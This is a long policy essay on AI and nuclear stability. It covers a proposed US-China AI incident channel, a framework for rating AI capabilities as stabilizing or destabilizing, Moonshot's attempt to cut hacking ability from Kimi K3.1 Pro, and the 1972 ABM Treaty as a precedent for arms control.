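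For this reason, several proposals put routine contact ahead of the emergency line. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, use the 1998 US-China agreement on military encounters at sea as a model. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. China suspended the maritime talks in 2022, after the speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, but resumed them in 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that technical experts share research on model risks without negotiating. Tsinghua CISS, Sun's institute, suggests starting with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse by groups outside either government.

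Routine use also makes an alert easier to believe. Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese power company, and officials in Beijing think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They expect Washington to send an alert after 80 percent of accidents, but also after 40 percent of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. An alert then lowers the probability they assign to a deliberate attack from 50 to 33 percent. Without one, it rises to 75 percent, so opening a channel makes silence more alarming. If they expected a false alert after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, because they had checked many earlier alerts about small incidents and found them true, an alert would lower the probability to 11 percent.

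Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe a danger that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either capital only minutes to judge what the other government had done. The proposals they cover, also summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, include a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI, and rules that would put nuclear systems off limits and require human control over major cyberattacks. With only minutes available, the rules matter more than the hotline because they don't depend on the two governments talking during the crisis.

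### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Two contributors to RAND's 2025 volume disagree about how openness affects the AI race. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, believes the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when no government can tell how far the others have got. She compares it to 1945–1962, when Washington and Moscow went through repeated crises while each was deeply unsure of the other. AI progress is harder to see than missiles were because it happens in private code, data and computing clusters. Kreps argues that if development went faster and rivals could follow it, they would have fewer years in which to misjudge each other. She also expects AGI to help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, so that rival governments could work from similar forecasts.

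Her argument assumes moderate openness. Governments would see test results, the scale of training runs and companies' disclosures, but not model designs. She concedes that a country that opened up while its rival stayed secret could end up worse off, and that China might prefer secrecy.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. Racing companies cut corners, and he points out that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors dropped theirs. Outside testers used to have months to test some new models, but by 2025 they had days or weeks. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Hotlines may be too slow for that unless governments prepare them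 in advance. The Cold War powers had many years to develop and discuss their ideas about deterrence, whereas AI could change the military balance within weeks or months.

Both could be right about the mechanism they describe, in which case the dispute is over how much a faster pace raises the yearly risk of war. Doubling the pace lowers the total risk only if it less than doubles the yearly risk. Suppose the uncertain period would last ten years at the present pace, with a 1 percent chance of war each year, or about 10 percent in total. Doubling the pace would cut the period to five years. If the yearly risk stayed at 1 percent, the total would fall to about 5 percent, as Kreps hopes. If haste raised the yearly risk to 2 percent, the total would again be about 10 percent, and at 4 percent it would be about 18 percent.

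The events of 2026 support Brundage somewhat more than Kreps. The Hugging Face attack was the kind of failure he expected from companies that rush. The cargo ship fits both accounts. Kreps had warned that a model's invented fact could pass along a chain of decisions and cause an escalation, and she wanted armed forces to prepare procedures for this early. Only some of the openness she argued for exists. Anyone can compare released models on an index such as Raschka's, but a sudden jump would appear first in the models that companies keep private. The history she relies on also fits her case poorly, because the Cuban crisis came after American satellites had settled the question of the missile gap and Gilpatric had told Moscow so.

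The two agree on more than their titles suggest. Both would treat companies' use of computing power as a visible sign of progress, and Brundage wants governments to give notice of major releases and significant upgrades. RAND's editors suspect that the answer depends partly on whether competition makes openness less likely. Tighter chip controls and American accusations of distillation give Chinese companies a reason to disclose less, since a report of rapid progress could be used to argue for further restrictions.

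### A sudden jump in one laboratory

While training a model, an American company might find that the model can break into well-protected networks, a skill that nobody had predicted at this stage. Even if the model had attacked no one, the company would probably tell the US government. The September agreement does not include companies in the channel, so officials would choose whether to pass the news on. They would have to decide whether a new ability counts as an "incident". Bessent's description, a serious incident involving a country's models, suggests that something has to go wrong first.

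If they do decide to tell Beijing, their message would reveal something Chinese leaders did not know. It would resemble Gilpatric's speech more than Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, which gave an innocent reason for something Moscow could already see. Chinese leaders might take it as a warning, a boast or a threat. They would also learn which company their spies should concentrate on.

The previous section's test, which compares the expected benefit of sabotage with the saboteur's loss, shows what might change their minds. Suppose, using invented figures, that sabotage would stop the project half the time and that China would lose 15 from it.

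| What Beijing learns | Chance it gives to a breakthrough | Loss if the breakthrough is real | Expected benefit of sabotage | Worth 15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80 | 4 | No |
| A bare alert | 90% | 80 | 36 | Yes |
| An alert, with help to limit the harm | 90% | 30 | 13.5 | No |
| The truth, from its own spies | 90% | 100 | 45 | Yes |

Sending a bare alert is worse than successfully keeping a breakthrough secret, but better than trying to hide it and having it leak, because Chinese leaders who uncover a hidden breakthrough will also wonder why Washington hid it. American officials therefore have to guess how long the secret would last. It is unlikely to last long, because companies usually sell their models within months and several laboratories may be close to the same discovery.

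The help in the third row has to be something Beijing can use or check. With a hacking model, Washington could hand over the list of flaws the model had found in widely used software, so that Chinese engineers could fix them before anyone exploited them. That would protect Chinese banks and hospitals and reveal little about how the company trained the model, but American intelligence agencies would lose some flaws they might have wanted to use. Washington would give up less by promising to keep the model away from the armed forces, but Chinese officials could not see whether it was keeping that promise.

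Regular notices would also reduce alarm. Under the Stockholm rules, governments announced military exercises long before they began, so one more announcement frightened nobody. If Washington and Beijing each gave notice of every AI training run above a certain size, along with the results of a few agreed tests, a surprising result would come in a routine report. Any message sent through a channel that nobody had used before would look like an emergency.

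## Which AI capabilities are stabilizing and which are destabilizing?

A government that hears of a rival's new AI skill has to decide how much to worry. A model that can find submarines and a model that can spot false alarms would change the risk of war in opposite directions, even if engineers trained them in much the same way. Schelling doubted that experts could sort weapons permanently into safe and dangerous kinds, but the Cambridge school's arguments suggest five questions to ask about any capability in a particular rivalry:

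- Does it threaten the other side's ability to retaliate?
- Does it reward whoever moves first?
- Does it leave leaders less time to decide?
- Does it make an accident more likely?
- Can its owner hide it until using it?

The question about retaliation matters most, because a government that could lose its missiles in one attack has reason to fire early whatever the other answers are. The table gives rough answers for eight capabilities, assuming that only one side has the capability.

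| Capability | Threatens retaliation? | Rewards moving first? | Less time to decide? | More accidents? | Easy to hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking submarines and mobile missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through higher alert | Partly |
| Missile defence | Yes, after a first strike | Yes | No | No | No |
| Early warning | No | No | No | Fewer, unless fooled | Partly |
| Advice to nuclear commanders | No | No | Depends on use | Depends on use | Yes |
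| Cyberattack on command systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber defence | No | No | No | Fewer | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons | Depends on the target | Often | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Indirectly | Yes | Yes, over months | Yes | Yes |

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles protect a country's ability to retaliate because an attacker cannot find them all. In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops for nuclear and AI specialists on how AI might change this by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reported that the participants thought advanced AI could badly damage nuclear stability but disagreed about how. At one workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's launchers well enough to target them. Another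 group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought the launchers' owner could evade the tracking system by feeding it false data.

Geist and Lohn gave as much weight to what governments believe a technology can do as to what it can do. They wrote that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing", and that a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that did. They did not explain why, but a nearly effective system would tempt its owner to strike while its rival still had missiles it could fire before losing them. RAND's announcement of the study, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), added that a government might want such a system only as leverage in bargaining, and that its rival could not be sure of this.

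In RAND's 2025 volume on the AI race, James Fearon disputes the fear that AI could let a country disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store of warheads at nearly the same moment. That takes thousands of steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole attack. To give an example that is not Fearon's, if a country has 200 launchers and an attack on each one succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent, it is about 82 percent. An attacker would have only simulations to tell it which success rate was right, and could lose its own cities if they were wrong.

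Fearon notes that the rival can also make the problem harder by using decoys, choosing routes at random, and stationing submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal. Geist, who co-wrote the 2018 study, argued in a 2023 book that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also thought that AI would probably not end mutual assured destruction.

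Fearon concedes that AI might make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, and that the resulting arms buildup could be dangerous as well as expensive. He thinks a planned attack would still be unlikely, but that in an intense crisis each side's fear of the other could do more harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) go further in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, arguing that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to strike. In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*, two of them explained that this would happen because a government that thought its forces were vulnerable would have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

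### Whether cheap engineering changes the answer

The main reply to Fearon since then is economic. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker would have to do together: stop the enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, its mobile launchers and its silos, intercept whatever survived, and overcome the reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He argues that cost has been the obstacle, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

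He would look for submarines with radar satellites, which can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and with laser satellites, which can see about 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found. He also thinks more accurate missiles could use very small warheads to destroy silos, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions and leaders would find it easier to order.

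Pimpale's figures support a smaller saving. In the accounts he uses, from two American rocket companies, research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper parts and assembly. Pimpale expects some of this, because the price of a specialised part often reflects design and testing more than materials.

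Pimpale's missile defence example needs even more. A missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a tenfold fall in the price of interceptors would only make the two equal. In his favourable case, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold fall. But the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that interceptors only have to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. If the strike destroyed nine in ten, one perfect interceptor for every ten missiles the enemy started with would be enough. Cheap interceptors and accurate tracking are therefore much more dangerous when one country has both. Even then, the victim could retaliate with torpedoes, bombers or smuggled bombs.

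Satellites and interceptors take years to build, and a rival can see them being deployed. That gives the rival time to respond, but Pimpale expects the response to raise the risk of war. Before the American or Chinese system worked, a country that thought it was losing its deterrent would build more missiles and rely more on launching them on warning of an attack. Fearon and Pimpale disagree about whether a disarming strike would succeed, but both accept that preparing for one could be harmful.

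Some countermeasures are alarming too. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean and evade American missile defences. It has to steer itself because radio signals travel poorly under water. Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, can also approach from unexpected directions. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) judges its effect on stability to be ambiguous. The missile could help Russia retaliate, but if Russia launched it early in a crisis to protect it, other governments might think an attack had begun.

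### Warning and advice

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. AI that quickly compared satellite data with radar and other sources might settle such a doubt sooner. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, list greater confidence in warnings as one benefit commercial technology could bring to nuclear security, but they also list new threats to nuclear forces.

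Reliable warning of an attack is good for both sides, whichever of them has it. Americans are safer if Russian and Chinese radar operators can tell a flock of birds from a missile, so the United States could gain by helping them do it. AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile would land in 25 minutes and analysts need 10 to judge the warning, leaders have 15 left. AI that did the analysts' work in two minutes would give them 23. This helps only if leaders use the extra time to think. The armed forces might instead use the speed to launch sooner, which would leave leaders no better off. The system could also cause a war if an enemy were able to feed it false signals.

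AI that advises leaders during a crisis is harder to judge. Geist and Lohn thought a proven adviser could reduce human error and make each side easier for the other to understand. Some workshop participants worried that governments would start using it before it was reliable, and others that an enemy would hack it or corrupt its training data. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI short of superintelligence could miss things that people grasp by intuition, and that officials under pressure could come to depend on it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026), modernising American nuclear command requires attention to governance as well as better equipment.

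The effect of an AI adviser would depend partly on its purpose. One that listed innocent explanations for a warning would slow a crisis down, while one that recommended targets would speed it up. The same language model could do either job, depending on instructions that a rival could not see.

Automatic retaliation looks stabilizing on some of the five questions and destabilizing on others. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known in the West as the "dead hand", to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. Leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning, which makes a crisis calmer. But a fault in the system could start a war, and a government could also use automation to bully others. In War on the Rocks, researchers who surveyed British members of parliament and the public gave the example of Russia invading Estonia and threatening nuclear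 war if NATO came to help. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, mentions experiments in which automated threats seemed more believable because people had less control over them.

### Attacking and defending networks

Cyberattack on nuclear command systems is the most destabilizing capability in the table. It could stop the other side's orders from reaching its missiles. It works best when the attacker moves first, because the attacker loses its hidden access once the defender finds and fixes the flaw. The victim may not know about the attack. Rendall and colleagues describe a government that enters a confrontation confident in its forces, unaware that its enemy has already compromised them.

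Fearon worries less about the nuclear forces themselves. Governments already keep much of their command equipment off outside networks and could isolate it more strictly. Any interruption from hacking would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes. He even sees a calming effect if both sides are good at hacking, since neither could be sure its own weapons would work and each would hesitate to start a complicated operation. If only one side had the skill, it could help that side win a conventional war.

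Cyber defence is the most stabilizing capability. A country that finds and repairs flaws in its own command systems makes its retaliation more certain without threatening anyone. But an AI model that can find flaws to repair can also find flaws to exploit, because both tasks require reading the code and noticing what is wrong. The model's owner decides whether to send the finding to a repair team or to an intelligence agency.

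Published models make that decision harder to control. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking in July tests by British and American government institutes. TechInformed describes another test, a simulated break-in to a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models completed 28.5. The institutes judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks without human help once someone directed it and gave it a way in. Nuclear command networks are much harder targets, but K3.1 Pro followed three months later and was far better at exploiting flaws.

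### Cutting the hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to remove part of this ability before publishing K3.1 Pro, after noticing during training that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the released model with a version trained with them left in.

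The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux operating system. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
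| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points the model would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which would slow some attackers down. But a model that solves four in five such tasks is still a capable hacking tool. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can also train the model on the material the company left out.

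The model kept its general coding ability after the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. That probably explains why so much hacking skill remained, since a model that understands how a large program works also understands much of how to break it. A harsher cut might have removed more, but it would probably also have weakened ordinary programming, which customers pay for. The experiment covers one skill and one method, so other dangerous abilities may be easier to separate from useful ones.

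According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot had the limited aim of not letting open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the cuts to Kimi's hacking ability mattered, because the uncut model would have scored well above DeepSeek's. Moonshot also argued that open models help organisations check old software that nobody else looks at, and the cuts presumably made its model a little worse at this.

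In October the Chinese government proposed a similar legal distinction. It would ban exports of AI technology that generates or alters malicious software but only restrict exports of AI tools that find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne. This makes sense because defenders need to find flaws but have much less use for malicious software. K3.1 Pro shows how hard the distinction is to apply to a general model.

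An open hacking model does not give Beijing an advantage over Washington in the way a secret one would, because Americans can download it too. It helps criminals and small groups more. Fearon expects this to be the larger danger from AI, especially with biological and chemical weapons. The five questions are about two rivals, so they would not cover most of this danger. Both governments also have a reason to reduce dangers from third parties together, as they did when they discouraged other countries from building nuclear weapons.

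### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon's effect on stability depends on what it threatens. Armed drones that guard a border without crossing it don't threaten anyone's missiles. Underwater drones that follow submarines could threaten a country's ability to retaliate, even if they carried no explosives. In both cases, software that reacts faster than people can intervene raises the risk of accidents.

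Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can hit them. He cites drones, which have helped Ukraine hold off Russian advances. But he also notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American bases in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Sensors can find bases and aircraft carriers, so the side that fires accurate missiles first gains an advantage. Spreading out the targets would reduce that advantage, just as spreading out nuclear missiles makes them harder to destroy in a first strike.

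Small drones can also threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Fearon cites the raid as evidence that a country could smuggle in a means of retaliation. The raid is equally good evidence that cheap conventional weapons can damage part of a nuclear arsenal, though Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were untouched and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A rule against attacking nuclear forces with drones would be clearer than a rule about how much autonomy a drone may have.

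### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that improves AI could upset the military balance more than any single weapon, although it threatens a rival's ability to retaliate only through what it helps to invent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a small lead could grow, because better AI helps a country build the next generation sooner and gives it an advantage in other technologies. The lagging country might find it practically impossible to catch up while this lasted.

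If AI made research ten times as fast, a country that stayed three months behind, as China's best downloadable model is now, would lack roughly 30 months of progress at today's pace. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold speedup, is likely if companies keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down.

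An OpenAI paper applies the same idea to submarines. In its scenario, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's life. The scenario is an assumption, and Fearon would reply that ideas take time to become equipment, because somebody has to build the sensors, put them in the sea and train crews to use them.

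Faster research would also produce quieter submarines and better decoys. Participants in the 2017 workshops suggested that every destabilizing technology has a stabilizing counter. If two countries did research at similar speeds, each could probably develop the counter before the other deployed the threat. The danger comes when one country is much faster, or when one cannot tell how fast the other is. Companies do this work on their own computers, where a rival would see little of it.

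A country could try to reassure its rivals without giving up faster research. The paper on hardware guarantees proposes using features built into AI chips to show that a country's AI work will not undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power shifts. The guarantee would restrict anti-submarine research but not medical research. That distinction would be hard to enforce through a chip, because the mathematics for finding a faint signal in the sea may be the same as for finding a tumour in a scan.

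### The older argument over offence and defence

Political scientists have been trying to sort military technology into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds for decades. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis asked why countries that want only to be safe end up frightening each other. He thought this depended on whether attacking was easier than defending, and on whether others could tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A country can protect itself without alarming anyone if defending is easier and the weapons can be told apart. If attacking is easier and the weapons look the same, even peaceful countries have to arm, and each has a reason to strike first.

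Jervis followed the Cambridge school in reversing the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive" for nuclear weapons. A missile submarine aimed at cities counts as defensive, while a shield against missiles may not. AI does not change this reasoning, which is why better submarine tracking looks so destabilizing in the table, even though it sounds like coastal defense.

Jervis's critics doubted that anyone could apply the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Governments had already tried to at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, when they discussed banning offensive weapons. Britain and the United States considered battleships defensive and submarines offensive, but several countries with smaller navies thought the reverse. A general AI model is harder to classify than a battleship because its owner can change its purpose with new instructions. Lamberth and Scharre show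 that the judgement can also depend on the setting. Governments banned expanding bullets in war in 1899, but police forces now use them widely because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander.

In 1984 Jack Levy objected that scholars defined the offence–defence balance in several incompatible ways and that the idea was too vague to be useful. Others later proposed comparing what an attacker and a defender each have to spend, as Pimpale does for missile defence. His answer changes with the assumed price of an interceptor, and nobody knows what one will cost in 2035. AI is also hard to measure because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise.

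The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 2001 that how armies use their weapons matters more than the weapons themselves. Troops who spread out and use cover can survive firepower that would destroy troops who don't. The effect of AI advice also depends on what officers do with it. Keir Lieber, whose work on missile accuracy Pimpale cites, found little evidence that leaders chose war because they thought technology favoured attack. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, though his pre-1945 cases did not involve weapons that could remove a country's ability to retaliate.

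Leaders have also misjudged the offense-defense balance. Before 1914 many European generals thought attackers had the advantage, and their war plans depended on moving quickly. Attackers then suffered very heavy casualties against machine guns and trenches. A similar mistake about AI could be dangerous even if Fearon is right about submarines, because governments would act on the belief long before a war tested it.

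Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND volume that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are often identical in function. They want leading countries and companies to agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military AI recognisable. These standards would help a government tell a military system from a commercial one, but they would not show whether a military system was guarding a harbour or hunting missile submarines.

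Geist and Lohn report that some of the 2017 workshop participants thought it would be easier to control the equipment around the AI than the AI itself. In their view, governments could monitor and limit the sensors that AI would need for tasks related to nuclear war. Software for tracking submarines is useless without data from satellites, drones or listening devices. A missile defence needs radars and interceptors, which a rival can count from space.

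## What the 1972 ABM Treaty shows about restraining a destabilizing technology

On May 26, 1972, U.S. President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow, agreeing that missile defenses were too dangerous to develop freely. Each country gave up the right to defend its whole territory against the other's missiles, and the treaty lasted thirty years. It is the closest precedent for an agreement limiting AI that could upset nuclear deterrence, so it matters why two hostile governments accepted it and whether similar reasons could apply again.

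### How a shield can invite an attack

Missile defence works best against a retaliation that a first strike has weakened. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of superpower arms control, describes theorists' concern about defences that could stop such a "ragged" retaliation. Suppose country B has 1,000 nuclear warheads and country A has 200 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. If A strikes first and destroys 85 percent of B's warheads, B has 150 left to fire, and the interceptors stop them all.

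That gives B a reason to build more warheads. Before A had interceptors, 150 of B's warheads would have landed after A's first strike. To land 150 despite A's 200 interceptors, B needs 350 to survive, and if only 15 percent survive, it must start with about 2,330. That is more than 1,300 extra warheads, nearly seven for each interceptor. If B instead protected its missiles well enough for half to survive, 700 warheads would be enough.

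Real interceptors often miss, and an attacker can confuse them with decoys, but the problem remains because a cautious government will assume that the other side's defence works. According to *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967* (1967), a record of a January 1967 meeting, Jerome Wiesner told President Johnson that if both countries built missile defences, more people would die in a nuclear war, because each side would overbuild to compensate. His evidence was that the United States had enlarged its bomber force in response to Soviet anti-aircraft defences.

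### Kosygin's objections in 1967

Soviet leaders did not see it this way at first. They were already building a defence around Moscow with an interceptor that NATO called Galosh, which they had shown in a 1964 parade. On January 21, 1967, Johnson wrote to Kosygin, the Soviet premier, proposing talks to slow the arms race. At a news conference in London the next month, Kosygin said that defensive systems could not cause an arms race because they prevented people from being killed.

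Kosygin was blunter in private. McNamara had argued that missile defence was a poor investment because an enemy could overcome it more cheaply by adding missiles. The State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) contains an American official's notes from the British record of Kosygin's talks. Kosygin called McNamara's attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way to kill people. Yet he also said he fully understood how one side's defences could stimulate the other side's offence, that missile defences were very costly, and that he did not want to develop them. His main objection was that if both countries gave up defences, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons.

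Soviet policy was already shifting. Six days after the news conference, *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, described Kosygin's remarks as an offer to discuss both offensive and defensive weapons (Anderson, 1967, *Russians Agree to Missile Talks*). On February 27 Kosygin told Johnson that he was willing to continue exchanging views.

The two leaders met in June at Glassboro, New Jersey, where McNamara made the American case over a lunch that broke up before he had finished. The State Department's summary, *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, records that Kosygin was still shocked by the comparison of costs and would agree to talks only if they covered both offensive and defensive weapons. Johnson and McNamara replied that they had always meant both. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later said privately that McNamara should have explained his argument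 to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited him.

Kosygin had his own reasons to save money. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from Glassboro records his complaint that Soviet agencies kept asking for more funds for construction and development, and went away unhappy. But he thought talk of cutting military budgets was academic while the United States was fighting in Vietnam. Formal negotiations did not begin until November 1969. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would conclude a treaty on missile defence together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons, roughly the combination Kosygin had asked for.

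### Did American ideas persuade Moscow?

Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited the change largely to American experts. He called them an epistemic community, a network of specialists whose knowledge gives them authority with governments and who share beliefs about how things work and what policy should achieve. In his account, the American government based its negotiating position on the arms controllers' ideas, which then spread to the Soviet Union and became the foundation of the treaty.

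Adler's notes describe some of the contacts between American and Soviet experts. The American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at a 1964 meeting in India of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West. A smaller group of American and Soviet specialists met for ten years from 1965. Adler also credits the experts with helping to work out bargaining positions, means of verification, regular reviews and conditions for withdrawal. But Maurer found in his archival work that Pentagon officials insisted on the withdrawal clause despite the doubts of the supporters of stability.

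A rival explanation is that both governments doubted the technology would work and feared its cost. An American briefing to NATO, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), warned that a fully effective missile defence would also need better air defences and a shelter programme, both expensive. Cameron describes senators attacking Nixon's system as costly and technically infeasible. In *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), prepared for defending the agreements, American officials conceded that American defences "would be limited in any case" and that an ABM race might not win political support. Soviet leaders had similar motives, and Adler himself lists several, including savings for the civilian economy, the American lead in technology, and a wish to be recognised as an equal.

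Kosygin's remarks in London are a problem for both explanations. By February 1967 he could state the American argument accurately and disliked the price of missile defence, but he still defended it. The Americans then began their own system, which Soviet leaders expected to be better than theirs, and a ban would stop it. The Soviet Union had also nearly caught up in missile launchers, so it could accept limits without being stuck in second place. These changes probably did more than any conference paper to make a treaty attractive in Moscow.

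Still, fear of a better American shield does not explain why the limits were so low. The two countries could have agreed on a dozen sites each, but they settled on almost none. That makes sense only if both accepted that a nationwide defence was undesirable even for its owner, or at least not worth having if the other side had one too. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, a case study of the scientists' meetings, takes a similar view. It concludes that if the meetings had any effect, it was to make Soviet negotiators willing to propose extensive limits, but that the treaty might well have come about without the meetings.

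### What the treaty allowed and banned

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend their capital and one field of intercontinental missiles. Each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors within a 150-kilometre radius. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States protected a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American site became active in October 1975 and closed within months because it cost too much to run.

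Much of the treaty limits radars, because they were the slowest part of a defence to build. A government could produce interceptors in a factory and store them out of sight, but radars that could guide them across a whole country were huge buildings that took years to finish. Each country could put early-warning radars only at the edge of its territory, facing outward, because an inland radar could help interceptors protect the area around it.

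This made cheating unattractive. In Aschenbrenner's argument about AI, a side that cheats wins if it can gain a decisive advantage before its rival notices and responds. Suppose that a nationwide radar network takes six years to build, that satellites spot it within a year, and that the other side needs three more years to add enough warheads to overwhelm it. The other side would then have those warheads at least two years before the network was finished.

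The treaty also banned ways of getting around the limits. Neither country could develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. A launcher could not fire more than one interceptor at a time or reload rapidly. Neither side could give ordinary anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test them "in an ABM mode". The testing rule mattered because the weapons looked alike, but observers could check how a country tested them. The treaty also barred both countries from giving their missile defences to allies.

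Each country checked the other's compliance using "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. A Standing Consultative Commission would discuss doubtful cases in private, and the two governments would review the treaty every five years. The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

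### The warheads that SALT left free

The treaty's companion, the Interim Agreement, was supposed to restrain offensive weapons for five years. It froze land-based missile launchers at about 1,050 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate ceilings for submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States had begun to deploy multiple warheads (MIRVs) in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

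| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic warheads, mid-1972 | about 5,700 | about 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads, September 1990 | 10,563 | 10,271 |

The 1972 figures are the Pentagon's. The 1990 figures come from data the two countries exchanged for the START treaty, whose rules undercounted the weapons on bombers, so the growth was probably larger than the table shows. Kosygin was right to expect money not spent on defence to go into offence. Nobody can say how many warheads each side would have built if it had also faced a nationwide shield, but by Wiesner's argument it would probably have built more.

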